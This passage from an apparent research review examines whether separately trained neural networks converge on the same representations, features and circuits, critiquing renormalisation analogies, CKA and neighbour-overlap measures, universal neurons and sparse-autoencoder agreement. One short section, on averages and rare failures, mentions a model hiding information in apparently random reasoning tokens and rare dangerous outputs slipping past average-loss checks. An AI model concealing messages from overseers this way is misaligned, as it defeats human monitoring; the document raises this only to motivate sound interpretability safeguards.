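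They are right about the counterexample, but their condition ensures only that the original spins are unaffected, not that the new ones summarise them well. If a new spin points up or down with probability ½ whatever the original spins do, the two probabilities add up to 1 and the condition holds, yet the new spin carries no information about the original ones.

Lin and colleagues raise a broader objection in the 2017 version of their paper, that renormalisation makes sense only once someone has specified which features to keep. To predict whether a liquid will burn someone's finger, one can ignore the positions and speeds of its roughly 10²³ particles and keep the temperature, but the temperature doesn't help predict whether the liquid is poisonous. Physicists studying magnets usually want large-scale averages, so they can take the choice for granted. But a network that learns to tell two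 kinds of fur apart may need the fine texture that block averaging removes.

Mehta and Schwab had accepted part of this in 2014. They noted that in tasks with labels, such as classification, the task determines what is relevant, and they limited their claim to learning without labels. Lin and colleagues allow that a generalised renormalisation, which replaces the change of scale with another operation, might still offer some intuition about networks.

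### A proof about a chain of spins

*Interpreting Deep Learning by Establishing a Rigorous Corresponding Relationship with Renormalization Group* (Gong and Xia, 2022) claims to prove that training a network is equivalent to renormalisation. The network takes a chain of N spins as input and has M output neurons, each of which applies an S-shaped function to a weighted sum and outputs ½ when the sum is zero. Gong and Xia assume that the best value of every weight is zero, so a perfectly trained network outputs ½ whatever its input.

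They then define a coupling J_t for the outputs at training time t by requiring

Z(J) = e^(N g(t)) × E[ Σ exp(J_t Σ_j u_j u_{j+1}) ]

Here Z(J) is the total weight of the original chain, u_j is the output of neuron j, the outer sum runs over all inputs, and E averages over the randomness in training. Gong and Xia prove that the adjustable function g(t) can be chosen so that J_t approaches 0 as training continues. Since repeated coarse-graining also takes the chain's own coupling to 0, they conclude that training does the same thing as renormalisation.

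The result depends on the choice of g. Once every output is ½, the definition reduces to

J_∞ = (4/M) [log Z(J) − N log 2 − N g(∞)]

For a long chain with J = 1 and as many outputs as inputs, the final coupling is 4 × (0.434 − g(∞)). If g ends at 0.434, as in Gong and Xia's proof, the coupling is 0. If g ends at 0.217, the coupling is 0.87, and if g is always zero, it is 1.74. The trained network is the same in all three cases. Their second theorem extends the result to networks with hidden layers but keeps both the zero weights and the adjustable function.

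A match with this fixed point would mean little even without those assumptions. The chain, a one-dimensional Ising model, has no phase transition at any positive temperature. At J = 1, spins twenty places apart have a correlation of only 0.004. The chain has critical behaviour only at absolute zero, where J is infinite, and not at J = 0, which Gong and Xia call the critical point. No large-scale structure remains at J = 0, so reaching it cannot show that the network has extracted any. A two-dimensional magnet would be a harder test, because it has a phase transition and the network would have to reproduce a particular exponent.

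### Averages and rare failures

Renormalisation predicts coarse statistics well, but a safety failure may depend on a single prompt. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a million, and its loss on that prompt is 10 instead of 2, its average loss rises by 0.000008, which is far too little to notice.

With repeated summing, a detail can fade from most of a distribution and still matter in its tails. After ten steps starting from the exponential distribution, the curve looks Gaussian. But a result more than five standard deviations above the mean is still about three times as likely as under a Gaussian, and one more than eight above is about ninety times as likely.

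To deal with this, Greenspan and colleagues want a bound on the effect of discarded detail. Researchers could test the bound by disturbing the discarded parts of a network and checking that the chosen measurement stays within a set tolerance. Greenspan and colleagues worry, for example, that a model might hide information in apparently random tokens as it writes out its reasoning, or that a circuit diagram that is accurate for some inputs might fail when the inputs change slightly.

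Testing with random disturbances would not be enough for a guarantee against attackers. Suppose a method discards 1,000 directions, and a disturbance of normal size in any one of them changes the measurement by 0.01. Random disturbances in all of them mostly cancel out, so the measurement typically changes by about 0.3, but an attacker who could make them all push the same way would change it by 10. A guarantee therefore needs a proof, or at least a search for the worst case. Greenspan and colleagues expect rigorous bounds in toy models and under restricted conditions, and warn that guarantees may weaken in realistic systems.

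A bound of this kind could hold for one network whether or not any other network resembled it, so this part of the programme could succeed even if networks have no universality classes. But researchers would have to establish the bound again for each new network.

### Similar solutions without a fixed point

Philosophers of science disagree about what universality adds to an explanation. One way to explain why a fluid and a magnet have the same critical exponent is to list what they have in common, such as three dimensions and short-range forces. Some philosophers think this leaves out the main point, and that renormalisation provides the explanation by showing why the many differences between the two systems do not matter. Others reply that the renormalisation calculation itself relies on the shared features, so those features still explain the shared exponent.

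A similar dispute arises in practice with networks. Similar training data doesn't show that two networks' other differences are harmless. In the shape-and-colour model, every run had the same data, but the runs still learned different rules.

A more specific account of the data would help. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, ask why image classifiers do well on new images when they have enough weights to memorise their training sets. They argue that the answer lies largely in how images are structured. Brightness tends to change slowly within an object and abruptly at its edges, and this happens at every scale. In photographs from a park in New Jersey, the power of the contrast at spatial frequency k followed

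S(k) = A/k^(2−η)

where A and η are constants. If η is zero, each doubling of the frequency adds the same amount of contrast, so the image has similar statistics at every magnification.

Batterman and Woodward think that networks detect correlations among three or more pixels, much as materials scientists use correlations at intermediate scales to predict how a material behaves in bulk. They also report that learning can fail on data without this kind of structure. They borrow from physics, but they locate the important regularities in the images, and their account does not depend on a fixed point in the network. The account concerns how well a network handles new images and does not establish that two networks will make the same mistakes.

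Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at similar solutions to similar problems, may be a better comparison than magnets. Octopuses and vertebrates independently evolved camera-like eyes, in which a lens focuses an image on a retina. In vertebrates, nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a gap in the retina, which causes a blind spot. Octopuses have no blind spot because their fibres run behind the cells. The need to form an image explains the lens, while the different wiring reflects how the eye happened to evolve in each lineage. Similarly, the data and the task might explain what networks share, and accidents of training might explain how they differ.

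This comparison makes weaker predictions than renormalisation does. It suggests that changing the task should change the shared solution, but it doesn't predict how quickly differences should shrink as data increase. It can also be too easy to apply, because one can always attribute a similarity to the problem and a difference to history. To test it, researchers would need to work out in advance which features a task requires, then check whether networks trained from different random weights share those features and differ in others.

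## Do networks' representations converge, and by which measure?

Huh and colleagues claim that representations become more alike as networks become more capable. By 2026 several groups had repeated their comparison of vision and language models and reached different conclusions about what converges. This is partly because they measured similarity differently, and no measure detects every difference between networks.

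### Two measures of similarity

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the overall arrangement of a set of inputs in two networks. Give both networks the same n inputs, counting an image and its caption as the same input, and record the activations in two tables, X and Y. Each table has one row per input and one column per neuron. After subtracting each column's mean,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

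where ‖·‖² adds up the squares of a table's entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. Rotating, reflecting or shifting a representation does not change it, and neither does multiplying the whole representation by one number. CKA therefore ignores the order of the neurons. Stretching a representation in a single direction does change it.

The nearest-neighbour score that Huh and colleagues used is called mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. As a formula, it is

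mKNN(X, Y) = average over inputs i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

where N_X(i) is the set of the k inputs closest to i in the first network and N_Y(i) is the same for the second. It ignores any change that leaves these sets alone, even one that alters every distance.

Suppose that two networks with one neuron each give these activations:

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Van | Rose | Tulip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
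| First network | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Second network | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

Every object has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the overlap for k = 1 is 1. But the cat is 10 away from the car in the first network and 20 in the second. Because each network has one neuron, CKA is the squared correlation between the two rows, which is only 0.25. The overlap also depends on k, and is 0.5 for k = 2.

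### Why large networks look alike by chance

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić show that CKA tends to be higher for wide networks even when they have nothing in common. Take two representations made of independent noise, with d_x and d_y columns of variance 1. The true covariance between a column of X and a column of Y is zero, but on n inputs the measured value is slightly off, and its square averages 1/(n − 1). CKA's numerator adds up these squares over all pairs of columns, so up to a constant factor its expected value is

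d_x d_y / (n − 1)

With 1,024 inputs and 1,024 neurons in each network, this sum is about 1,025, although each covariance is typically 0.03. Dividing by CKA's denominator does not remove the effect. For Gaussian noise in two networks of width d, CKA on n inputs is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.11 at a width of 128, 0.5 at 1,024 and 0.8 at 4,096.

Width also exaggerates real similarity. Gröger and colleagues prove that, with a fixed number of inputs, the measured CKA between two noisy copies of a shared signal approaches 1 as the networks get wider, whatever the true CKA is.

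Neighbour overlap hardly has this problem, because its chance level does not depend on width. That level is k/(n − 1), or about 1% for k = 10 and n = 1,024.

Depth has a separate effect. Researchers rarely know in advance which layers should match, so many report the highest score over all pairs of layers, as Huh and colleagues did. The more pairs there are, the higher the best one will be by chance. If the chance scores have mean μ and fluctuations of size σ that are no more extreme than a Gaussian's, the expected maximum over M pairs is at most

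μ + Cσ√(log M)

for some constant C. Two networks with 12 layers have 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers have 2,304. If the scores were independent and Gaussian, the highest would be about 2.6σ above the mean in the first case and 3.5σ in the second. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation should be smaller, but it comes on top of the width effect.

### Correcting by shuffling

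Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring how high the scores go when the inputs no longer correspond:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, T.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image gets a random one, using the same shuffle for every layer of the language model.
3. Compute all the scores again and keep the highest. Do this for, say, 500 different shuffles.
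4. Sort the 501 highest scores, including the real one, and take the 476th from the bottom as the threshold τ. Unrelated networks would exceed it at most 5% of the time.
5. Report (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if this is negative.

Shuffling only breaks the link between images and captions, leaving the networks' widths, depths and spread of activations unchanged. The correction can reverse the order of two pairs of networks. For example, a raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20, while a raw score of 0.70 with a threshold of 0.65 becomes 0.14.

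They applied this to 204 pairs, matching each of 12 language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families with each of 17 vision models. They followed the original study's set-up. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models.

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA, unbiased version | 0.65 | −0.01 |
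| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes measure rotates one set of points to fit the other as closely as possible and scores the remaining mismatch. Its row covers only 48 pairs because it is slow to compute. Results for video models were similar. Corrected CKA did not rise with language-model size, but neighbour overlap did if the video model was large enough.

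Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging only on local relations, meaning which inputs are close to which. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The Platonic hypothesis implies this weaker claim, because if two networks have the same overall arrangement of inputs, each input must have the same neighbours in both.

All 204 pairs remained more similar than chance on both CKA and neighbour overlap, so the dispute is about whether similarity grows with capability. *The Concept of Representation in ML* takes the result to suggest that the reported alignment may partly reflect spurious correlations. Such correlations may partly explain the trend in CKA, but they cannot explain the similarity that remains after shuffling.

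The evidence that local distances do not converge is weaker. It comes from a version of CKA that gives two inputs at distance r a similarity of exp(−r²/2σ²), so only close inputs count when σ is small. At σ = 0.1, most pairs of networks were no more alike than expected by chance. But at that σ, two inputs 0.5 apart have a similarity of only about 0.000004. If even the nearest neighbours are that far apart, every input is effectively isolated, and the measure cannot detect whether networks agree about distances.

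### Relations or distances?

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that comparing neighbour overlap with CKA changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and counts only which inputs are related, while CKA is global and depends on distances. They therefore built a global measure that ignores distances, and versions of the local and global measures that use them.

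You et al.'s global measure uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the smallest total length. The score is the fraction of links that two networks' trees share. On the same 204 pairs, with the same shuffling correction, this score generally rose with model size, as neighbour overlap did. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968. You et al. infer that networks also converge on global relations between inputs.

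To bring in distances, they gave each shared neighbour or link a weight of

exp(−|log(d_X/d_Y)|/τ)

where d_X and d_Y are its lengths in the two networks, each divided by the 90th percentile of that network's distances. Here τ is a tolerance and has nothing to do with the threshold above. If the two lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and 0.00007 at τ = 0.01. The trend columns below give the average rank correlation between neighbour overlap and model size within a family of models.

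| Tolerance τ | Neighbour overlap kept | Tree overlap kept | Trend with language-model size | Trend with vision-model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances ignored | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 86% | 83% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 39% | 35% | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 6% | 5% | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.2% | 0.29 | 0.36 |

A stricter tolerance has to lower the scores, so the fall in the second and third columns is not by itself evidence against convergence. The scores in the neighbour column are close to what we would expect if the lengths typically differed by 15% to 20%, which is fairly good agreement for a vision model and a language model.

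The trends are more informative, though only at the looser tolerances. Two networks that share 16% of their neighbours, about the best raw score in the original study, have roughly 1,600 neighbours in common. At τ = 0.0001 these have a total weight equivalent to one or two exact matches, so chance could easily hide a trend. At τ = 0.1 plenty of weight remains, yet the trend with language-model size has already dropped from 0.91 to 0.38, while the trend with vision-model size has barely changed. The match between language and vision models therefore improves with language-model size more clearly in which inputs are neighbours than in how close those neighbours are.

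Both papers find that agreement about neighbours grows with capability and that agreement about distances is weaker. They disagree about whether the convergence is only local, and the tree measure is less convincing on this question than it looks. In the six-object example, the first network's tree joins the dog to the car and the van to the rose, while the second's joins the dog to the rose and the tulip to the car. Both trees also contain cat–dog, car–van and rose–tulip, so they share three of their five links and score 0.6, even though the networks arrange the three pairs differently.

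Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Plato to Aristotle* that a minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and that these links make up at least half of the tree. In the vision and language models they examined, such links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared. The tree measure therefore mostly repeats neighbour overlap with k = 1, which helps to explain the correlation of 0.968. There were more of the other shared links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they increased with model size.

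How local a nearest-neighbour comparison is also depends on the number of inputs. Ten neighbours are the nearest 1% of 1,024 inputs but the nearest 0.001% of a million. Koepke and colleagues found that overlap between vision and language models collapses on much larger sets of inputs unless k, the number of neighbours compared, grows in proportion. They concluded that the networks share only coarse structure. As Shi and colleagues point out, keeping k at 10 while adding inputs tests agreement at ever shorter distances, so at least part of the collapse comes from the change of scale. Two networks may both place photographs of dogs in snow close together but differ on which ten of a thousand such photographs are nearest to a given one.

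### Did the correction remove a real trend?

The best defense of the Platonic representation hypothesis is that the shuffling correction may itself have flattened the trend in CKA. Shi and colleagues attribute the problem to taking the maximum over layers before correcting. The correction then subtracts the highest chance score from the highest real score, even though the two may come from different layers.

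Suppose that each of two language models has one layer that really resembles a vision model, and another that merely has a high chance score:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Real score of the matching layer | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Chance score of the matching layer | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Highest chance score of any layer | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Corrected maximum | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Matching layer corrected on its own | 0.33 | 0.44 |

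The matching layer has become more similar to the vision model, but the corrected maximum has fallen. This can happen with CKA because a layer's chance score grows with its effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which its activations vary substantially. Neighbour overlap has much less of this problem because its chance score is k/(n − 1) for every layer.

Something like this seems to have happened with real models. In the first LLaMA family, the correction changed the CKA trend from 0.68 to −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from the features of each model separately. When they fixed the layers in advance, halfway through the networks or at the end, the corrected trend with language-model size kept its original sign. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

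Results for the unbiased version of CKA support the same conclusion. This version removes the chance baseline with a formula instead of by shuffling, and its correlation with capability was still 0.65 before Gröger and colleagues applied their own correction, but −0.01 afterward. Shi and colleagues derive that shuffled scores for this version average zero and have a typical size of √2/n, or 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs. Subtracting something that small should rarely change a trend. The drop in correlation would make sense if the models' scores differed very little before the correction, or if the best of many shuffled layer pairs scored far above the typical one.

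Ramidi and Scharp (2026) offer a different argument for convergence, which is that simple linear maps can closely align separate networks' representations. Such a map may stretch some directions and shrink others, so the alignment could be close even where CKA is low. But a map between two layers of 1,024 neurons has more than a million adjustable values, enough to fit 1,024 inputs exactly whether or not the networks are related. A close fit therefore supports convergence only if the map also works on inputs not used to fit it.

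### Same relations, different distances

Networks can agree about every neighbour and still differ in CKA because they were trained with different objectives. Shi and colleagues prove this for two contrastive learners in an idealised world with finitely many inputs. With enough data, if one learner places two inputs at a squared distance D, the other places them at

2(1 − e^(−D/2t))

where t is a setting called the temperature. At t = 0.5, squared distances of 0.5 and 2 become 0.79 and 1.73. The second pair was four times as far apart as the first by this measure and is now only 2.2 times as far. Since the formula always increases with D, the learners agree on the order of all distances, and hence on all neighbours and on the spanning tree. Their CKA stays below 1 however much data they have.

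This helps the Platonic side somewhat, because it means that a low CKA need not indicate different knowledge of the world. It also exposes a gap in the original argument, because the idealised derivation by Huh and colleagues implies that networks agree on all distances, whereas their main evidence was about neighbours.

Two runs with the same objective can also differ, because in a deep linear network many sets of weights give the same outputs. Shi and colleagues show what decides between them in a linear autoencoder, which compresses its input with one set of weights and reconstructs it with another. In the simplest case there is one weight of each kind, e and w, and perfect reconstruction requires we = 1. Gradient descent with very small steps never changes e² − w², so this difference keeps its initial value C, and the run ends at

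e² = (C + √(C² + 4))/2

This is 2 for C = 1.5 and 0.5 for C = −1.5, so squared distances in the first representation are four times those in the second. A uniform stretch like this one doesn't affect CKA, but in a larger network the stretch can differ between directions, which does affect it.

More data cannot remove this difference between seeds, because C does not depend on the data. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can remove it by making e and w equal in size. Neighbours are more robust and change only where the stretching is large enough to reverse the order of two distances. Shi and colleagues confirmed the main predictions in simulations of the autoencoder and the contrastive learners, but several of these predictions failed in trained networks that did not meet the theorems' assumptions.

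### An experiment that could decide the matter

The 204 pairs do not show whether capability causes convergence, because the models differ in data, objective and training method as well as size. A better experiment would be to train vision and language models at several sizes, with several seeds at each size and the same data and objective within each family. Researchers could choose the matching layers using half of the inputs and measure similarity on the other half, so that selecting the maximum would not inflate the result.

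They should report unbiased CKA alongside neighbour overlap, with k a fixed share of the inputs. If both rise with size, that would support the Platonic hypothesis, and if only neighbour overlap rises, that would support the Aristotelian one. CKA could also stay flat while the relation between the two networks' distances comes closer to a single increasing curve, like the one that relates the two contrastive learners. The networks would then be converging on the order of distances across all the inputs, which is more than the Aristotelian hypothesis claims and less than the Platonic one does.

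The extra seeds would also show how much similarity to expect between two runs of the same language model. An overlap of 0.16 between a vision model and a language model looks low against a maximum of 1, but two such runs may not reach 1 either. A score of 0.16 would be much more impressive if they reached only 0.5 than if they reached 0.95.

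## Do the same features and circuits appear in separately trained networks?

Neighbour overlap and CKA compare how two networks arrange many inputs at once. They cannot show whether both networks contain a curve detector, or whether both detect curves by the same steps. Interpretability researchers need to know this because they usually study one network in detail and hope the results apply to others.

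Whether two networks share features is often confused with whether two sparse autoencoders, trained on the same network from different seeds, find the same features in it. Suppose a researcher trains one autoencoder on each of two networks and half of the features match. If two autoencoders trained on a single network also agree on only half, the networks may be as similar as this method can show. If those two autoencoders agree on 95%, the two networks probably differ.

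### Matching features one to one

Researchers look for features partly because single neurons are hard to interpret. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the usual explanation, that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then have to overlap, so one neuron can respond to several unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder reads an activation vector and estimates how strongly each feature is present. The decoder stores one direction per feature and adds up the directions of the active ones. To compare two autoencoders, researchers usually compare decoder directions by their cosine similarity,

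cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for perpendicular ones. The directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.8, enough to count as a match at the common threshold of 0.7. The threshold is strict in large spaces, since two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in size.

In a one-to-one matching, each feature may have only one partner. Suppose one list contains "dog" and "puppy", and the other contains only "dog", which has a similarity of 0.9 to the first and 0.75 to the second. Both pairs pass the threshold, but the matching accepts only one and leaves the other feature unmatched. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure, chooses the set of pairs with the highest total similarity.

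Cosine similarity makes sense only if both vectors use the same coordinates, as they do for two autoencoders trained on one network. Separately trained networks generally use different coordinates. Researchers can instead run both networks on the same text and correlate the activity of a neuron or feature in one with that of its possible matches in the other.

### Universal neurons

Gurnee and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used correlations of this kind to look for universal neurons, which respond to the same inputs in separately trained models. They found that 1% to 5% of neurons were universal.

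Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed such neurons through the training of five GPT-2 Small models, using 5 million tokens of text. For each neuron in one model, they found its highest correlation with any neuron in a second model. They then subtracted its highest correlation with random mixtures of the second model's neurons, and counted the neuron as universal if the difference exceeded 0.5. For example, a neuron whose highest correlation with a single neuron is 0.75 qualifies only if its highest correlation with the mixtures is below 0.25.

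By this test, 4.74% of neurons were universal after 100,000 training steps and 5.71% after 300,000, or about 2,100 of the model's 36,864 neurons. The 300,000-step figure depends heavily on the threshold, rising to 11.33% at 0.4 and falling to 2.41% at 0.6. Each comparison involved only two models, so presumably fewer neurons would qualify if they had to match in all the other models at once.

Over 80% of the universal neurons at one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) were still universal at the next one examined, and the most stable were in the last layers. When Nandan and colleagues set the output of all universal neurons to zero, the models' predictions changed substantially. They report that zeroing all the other neurons instead changed the predictions very little. Taken literally, this means that the models would make nearly the same predictions without 94% of their neurons. That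 would be very surprising, and the result needs replication.

Even without that result, universal neurons are good evidence that some features recur at the level of single neurons. But about 19 in 20 neurons had no clear counterpart. The features they help represent may still exist in the other model, spread over a different combination of neurons.

### The neurons can change within one run

The neurons involved in an ability can also change during a single training run, long after the ability has stopped improving. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, followed 169 pieces of Python grammar through the training of OpenCoder-1.5B on two trillion tokens. At each checkpoint, Wilam listed each piece's "carriers", the 5% of neurons that responded most to it compared with the same token outside its grammatical role. To measure noise, Wilam made each list twice from different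 prompts, and the two versions overlapped by about 0.84.

Some pieces of grammar constrain the next token. For example, Python requires a colon after "for x in y". Wilam could test 16 pieces in this way, and the loss at the constrained positions had mostly levelled off within the first 4% of training. But the carriers of all 169 pieces were still changing at the last checkpoint, though more slowly than before.

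Removing neurons showed that more than the labels had changed. At the end of training, removing the current carriers raised the loss by 0.40 more than removing random neurons did, equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct token by about a third. Only 14% of the neurons listed as carriers at the 4% mark were still listed at the end. Removing all the carriers from the 4% mark raised the loss by 0.14 more than removing random neurons did, a difference Wilam could not distinguish from chance.

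The changes were somewhat systematic. Of the neurons that left a list, 57% later returned to it, while only 17% of similar neurons that were also off the list at the time later appeared on it. There seems to be a lasting pool of neurons that can handle a piece of grammar, with different members most active at different times.

Nandan and colleagues found more stability, but the two studies selected very different neurons. A universal neuron stands out enough to have a close match in another model, while each of Wilam's lists contains 7,373 neurons, many near the cutoff. A study by Yao and colleagues, which Wilam describes, followed the circuit for subject-verb agreement in Pythia language models, including ten seeds of one model size. The important attention heads kept changing after accuracy had settled, but the important neurons narrowed from hundreds to a few dozen that mostly stayed the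 same. A small core of important neurons may therefore be much more stable than a long list.

OpenCoder was a single run, so it cannot show how much two runs differ. But requiring long lists of neurons to match across runs is an unreasonable test of universality, because OpenCoder would fail that test against its own earlier checkpoints.

### Features that match after a rotation

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. In a transformer with suitably simple normalisation, rotating this vector and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it leaves the network's outputs unchanged. A feature for French text could therefore point along (1, 0) in one network and (0, 1) in another. The cosine similarity between the two directions would be 0, but rotating one of them by a quarter turn would make it 1. Showing that the networks share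 their features requires a single rotation that aligns all of the features.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, argues that such a rotation accounts for most of the difference between transformers trained from different seeds. McCann ran the same text through two networks and fitted the rotation R that minimises

‖A₂R − A₁‖

where A₁ and A₂ hold the two networks' activations, one row per token. This is the same kind of fit as the Procrustes measure uses. The first test used a two-layer transformer with 104,448 weights, trained to check nested brackets of three types. The second used nine seeds of Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million weights.

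At most internal points in the networks, an autoencoder trained on one seed reconstructed another seed's activations less accurately than guessing the average activation would. After the rotation, it explained 98% to 99% of the variance in the bracket network and 85% to 99% in Pythia.

These percentages are weaker evidence of shared features than they seem. McCann also gave the bracket network's autoencoder random Gaussian vectors that had the same mean and covariance as real activations but contained nothing the network had computed from brackets. The autoencoder still explained 94% to 98% of their variance. So a high score after rotation may show little more than that the rotated activations are spread out in the right directions.

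A more informative test is whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both networks. In Pythia, the average correlation was below 0.08 before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. Between 15% and 51% of features reached a correlation above 0.5. The rotation therefore reveals real agreement between the networks, but many features still have no close equivalent.

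McCann also found that the fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. A random rotation in 512 dimensions should be about √(2 × 512), or 32.00, from no rotation, and the average distance in Pythia was 31.99. This fits with initial weights that favour no direction. But fitting a rotation to two networks with nothing in common should also give a random one, so the result only shows that the networks' coordinates are unrelated.

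The idea that the coordinates differ by a random rotation also conflicts with another of McCann's results. Before any rotation, the decoder directions of autoencoders trained on different Pythia seeds already matched closely, with an average best similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. Under a random rotation, the best match among about 4,000 candidates should have a similarity of only about 0.16. McCann attributes the close matches to the decoders aligning while the encoders read from rotated coordinates, but a random rotation should scramble both.

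The rotation claim is plausible because it rests on a real symmetry, but this evidence does not establish the claim. The tests also compare only networks that have the same architecture and at most 70 million weights.

### When two autoencoders disagree about one network

When two sparse autoencoders trained on the same network learn different features, the difference comes from the autoencoders rather than the network. In the best-known example, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that only about 30% of the features in a very large set matched across autoencoders trained with different random seeds.

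Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, repeated the test with an autoencoder limited to 15 features. They wanted to sort the sentences in a model's written reasoning into a few types, so they kept the feature list short and averaged activations over each sentence. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, compared seeds with feature lists of three sizes, using a Gemini model that turns texts into vectors for tasks such as search.

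| Study | Network | Features in the list | Matched across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | 15 | 93.3% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embedding model | 512 | 91.8% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embedding model | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embedding model | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | About 131,000 | About 30% |

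The studies used different networks, so the steady decline down the whole table may be partly coincidence. The three Gemini rows are a cleaner comparison, although Peng and colleagues trained only one extra seed at each size and allowed twice as many features to be active at once in the largest list.

The number of shared features rose even as the percentage fell. The two Gemini autoencoders shared 470 features at the smallest size, 3,564 at the middle size and 17,856 at the largest. The number of features without a match also rose, from 42 to 532 to 14,912.

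Peng and colleagues offer a theory of why this happens. They assume that each activation vector is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a very long list, and that some of these features are much more common than others. An autoencoder with room for m features does best to learn the common ones, since they help to reconstruct the most texts. Under further conditions, including a suitable limit on the number of active features, they prove that it recovers every feature whose frequency p_i satisfies

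p_i ≥ C × (total frequency of all features beyond the m most common)

where C is a constant. Let the i-th most common feature have a frequency proportional to 1/i². The total beyond the first m is then roughly proportional to 1/m, so the theorem guarantees a number of features proportional to √m. With a constant of 1, this would be 23 features out of 512, 64 out of 4,096 and 181 out of 32,768. The guaranteed number grows, but the guaranteed share falls from 4.4% to 0.6%.

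The guarantee is far weaker than the agreement that Peng and colleagues observed, but consistent with it. Each rare feature improves the reconstruction very little, so many choices of rare features are almost equally good, and the autoencoder's seed can determine which ones it learns. In the larger lists, common features were more likely than rare ones to reappear in lists of other sizes. About 70% of the features in the lists of 4,096 had a match in every larger list, up to 131,072.

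Related features add to the disagreement between seeds. An autoencoder with room for three features about pets can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately. If it has room for only two, it does best to learn "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no feature represents pets in general. Autoencoders trained from different seeds can therefore describe the same network with different features if they divide their space differently. Shi and colleagues' survey of superposition also mentions autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values but which still scored nearly as well as normal ones on several tests, so a good score doesn't prove that the features belong to the network.

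Peng and colleagues also compared two embedding models, Gemini and Nemotron, by when their features were active. Of the 131,072 features in each list, about 11,000 (8%) matched at a correlation of 0.7 and 27,000 (21%) at 0.5. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers did not train a second seed at that list size.

### A circuit that forms in every seed

Two networks could have the same features but combine them into different circuits. The induction circuit, which helps a transformer continue a repeated phrase, does seem to recur across separately trained transformers. If a text contains "the cat" and later "the", one attention head records at "cat" that the previous token was "the". When "the" appears again, a head in a later layer uses this record to find "cat" and predict it.

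In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied four seeds of a small transformer with 3 million weights and 16 attention heads. For each token in its context, they estimated how disturbances to each head's weights affected the prediction of that token relative to the average loss, which gave 16 numbers per token. They then drew a map on which tokens with similar numbers lie close together. Reordering the heads does not change which tokens have similar numbers, so one can compare the maps without first matching the heads across seeds.

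Word beginnings, digits, repeated phrases and other kinds of token tended to occupy the same parts of the map in all four seeds. Wang and colleagues call the overall structure and its development during training remarkably similar. But much of the similarity could come from a single direction, which accounted for 95% of the variation in their main seed and mostly reflects whether the heads as a group favour or suppress a token. An earlier result they cite is more specific evidence, because the same kind of measurement distinguished the heads of the induction circuit in all four seeds.

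### How small networks add

Modular addition has become the standard test of whether networks learn the same circuit, because the task is simple enough that researchers can work out nearly everything a small network does to perform it. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer used sines and cosines to do modular addition.

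The method places each number on a circle. With a modulus of 12, each unit is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The network represents them by their cosines and sines, (0, −1) and (−0.87, 0.5), and combines these using the rules for adding angles:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

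The point (0.5, 0.87) lies at 60°, which is the position of 2.

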